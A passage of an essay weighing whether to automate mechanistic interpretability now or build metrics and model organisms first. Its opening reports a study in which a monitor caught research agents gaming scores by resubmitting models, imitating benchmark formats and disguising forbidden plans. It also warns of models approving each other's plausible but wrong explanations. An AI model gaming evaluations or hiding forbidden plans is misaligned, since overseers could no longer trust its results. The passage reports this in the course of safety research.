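A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Even honest agents could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents and people may then miss the same errors and become confident in a wrong conclusion. This is the correlated case from the worked example, except that the mistakes are in the research itself. The risk would be particularly high if one language model proposed an explanation of a circuit and another approved it because it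 sounded right.

Opinions differ on how soon agents could do mechanistic work. In May 2026, a newcomer to the field ranked mechanistic interpretability second in *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* The author gave it five out of five for feedback, since researchers can steer a model and see what happens. That score seems too generous, because such tests often need careful controls. The author expected new methods to need human insight, but suggested that extra computation might make some of it unnecessary, with Activation Oracles and NLAs as examples. One commenter thought full reverse-engineering might be more tractable than other difficult parts of alignment, but doubted that current language models could make new advances in it. Another expected every field to be automated at about the same time, once models could do broad exploratory research.

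### Waiting, or building methods and metrics now

The case for waiting is mainly about cost. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the language model, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. If an agent could explain a circuit in the same eight hours as a person, 1,000 circuits would cost $32,000 instead of $1.2 million, not counting the computation for experiments. Nobody has shown that it can, but an agent that took ten times as long would still be much cheaper. A group that spent its budget this year on explaining circuits by hand might soon regret it, especially if new designs such as looped transformers made those circuits less relevant.

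Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, applies the bitter lesson to this kind of preparation. He expects almost all of it to become obsolete once AI systems are as capable as top human safety researchers. He still wants to do it because he aims to keep safety research at least a few months or years ahead. Work that will soon be obsolete can be worth doing if people need it in the meantime.

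Waiting for automated researchers is also less attractive if they arrive late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and stresses that it is uncertain. If the forecast is right, developers will have to audit much more capable models before they have automated interpretability researchers. The author recommends building benchmarks and model organisms now, which would give safety research some of the feedback it lacks.

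Better metrics matter most here, because agents can improve only what someone has found a way to score. Deciding what counts as a good explanation may be hard to delegate, but once people settle on a definition, such as the requirements of causal scrubbing, agents can search for explanations that meet it. Gao similarly hopes researchers could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1 by designing good metrics and optimising for them.

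The metrics also need to be the right difficulty. Gao's strictest tests give every current method a score of zero, so an agent could not tell a slightly better method from a useless one. Weaker tests can reward false circuits. Researchers could build a series of tests between these extremes and hide some from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did with their benchmarks. They could also train small networks whose mechanisms they know, and check whether the tests reject wrong explanations of those networks.

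This suggests postponing some mechanistic work and doing other work now. Explaining many more circuits in today's models by hand could probably wait, because agents may soon do it with little human effort and the results may not carry over to later models. Metrics, controls and model organisms are worth developing now, because they will be useful whether people or agents do the later work, and for checking learned decoders. A group would still need to explain some circuits by hand, since researchers who have never done it would struggle to notice when a metric gave a false explanation a high score or an agent accepted one.

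Potts thinks it can be reasonable to wait until theory takes less effort to develop, but that anyone who waits should hope someone else is doing the work now. A small company can postpone mechanistic research and adopt what others develop. If the largest laboratories all did the same, the automated researchers would start with few good metrics to work towards and few people able to judge their results.
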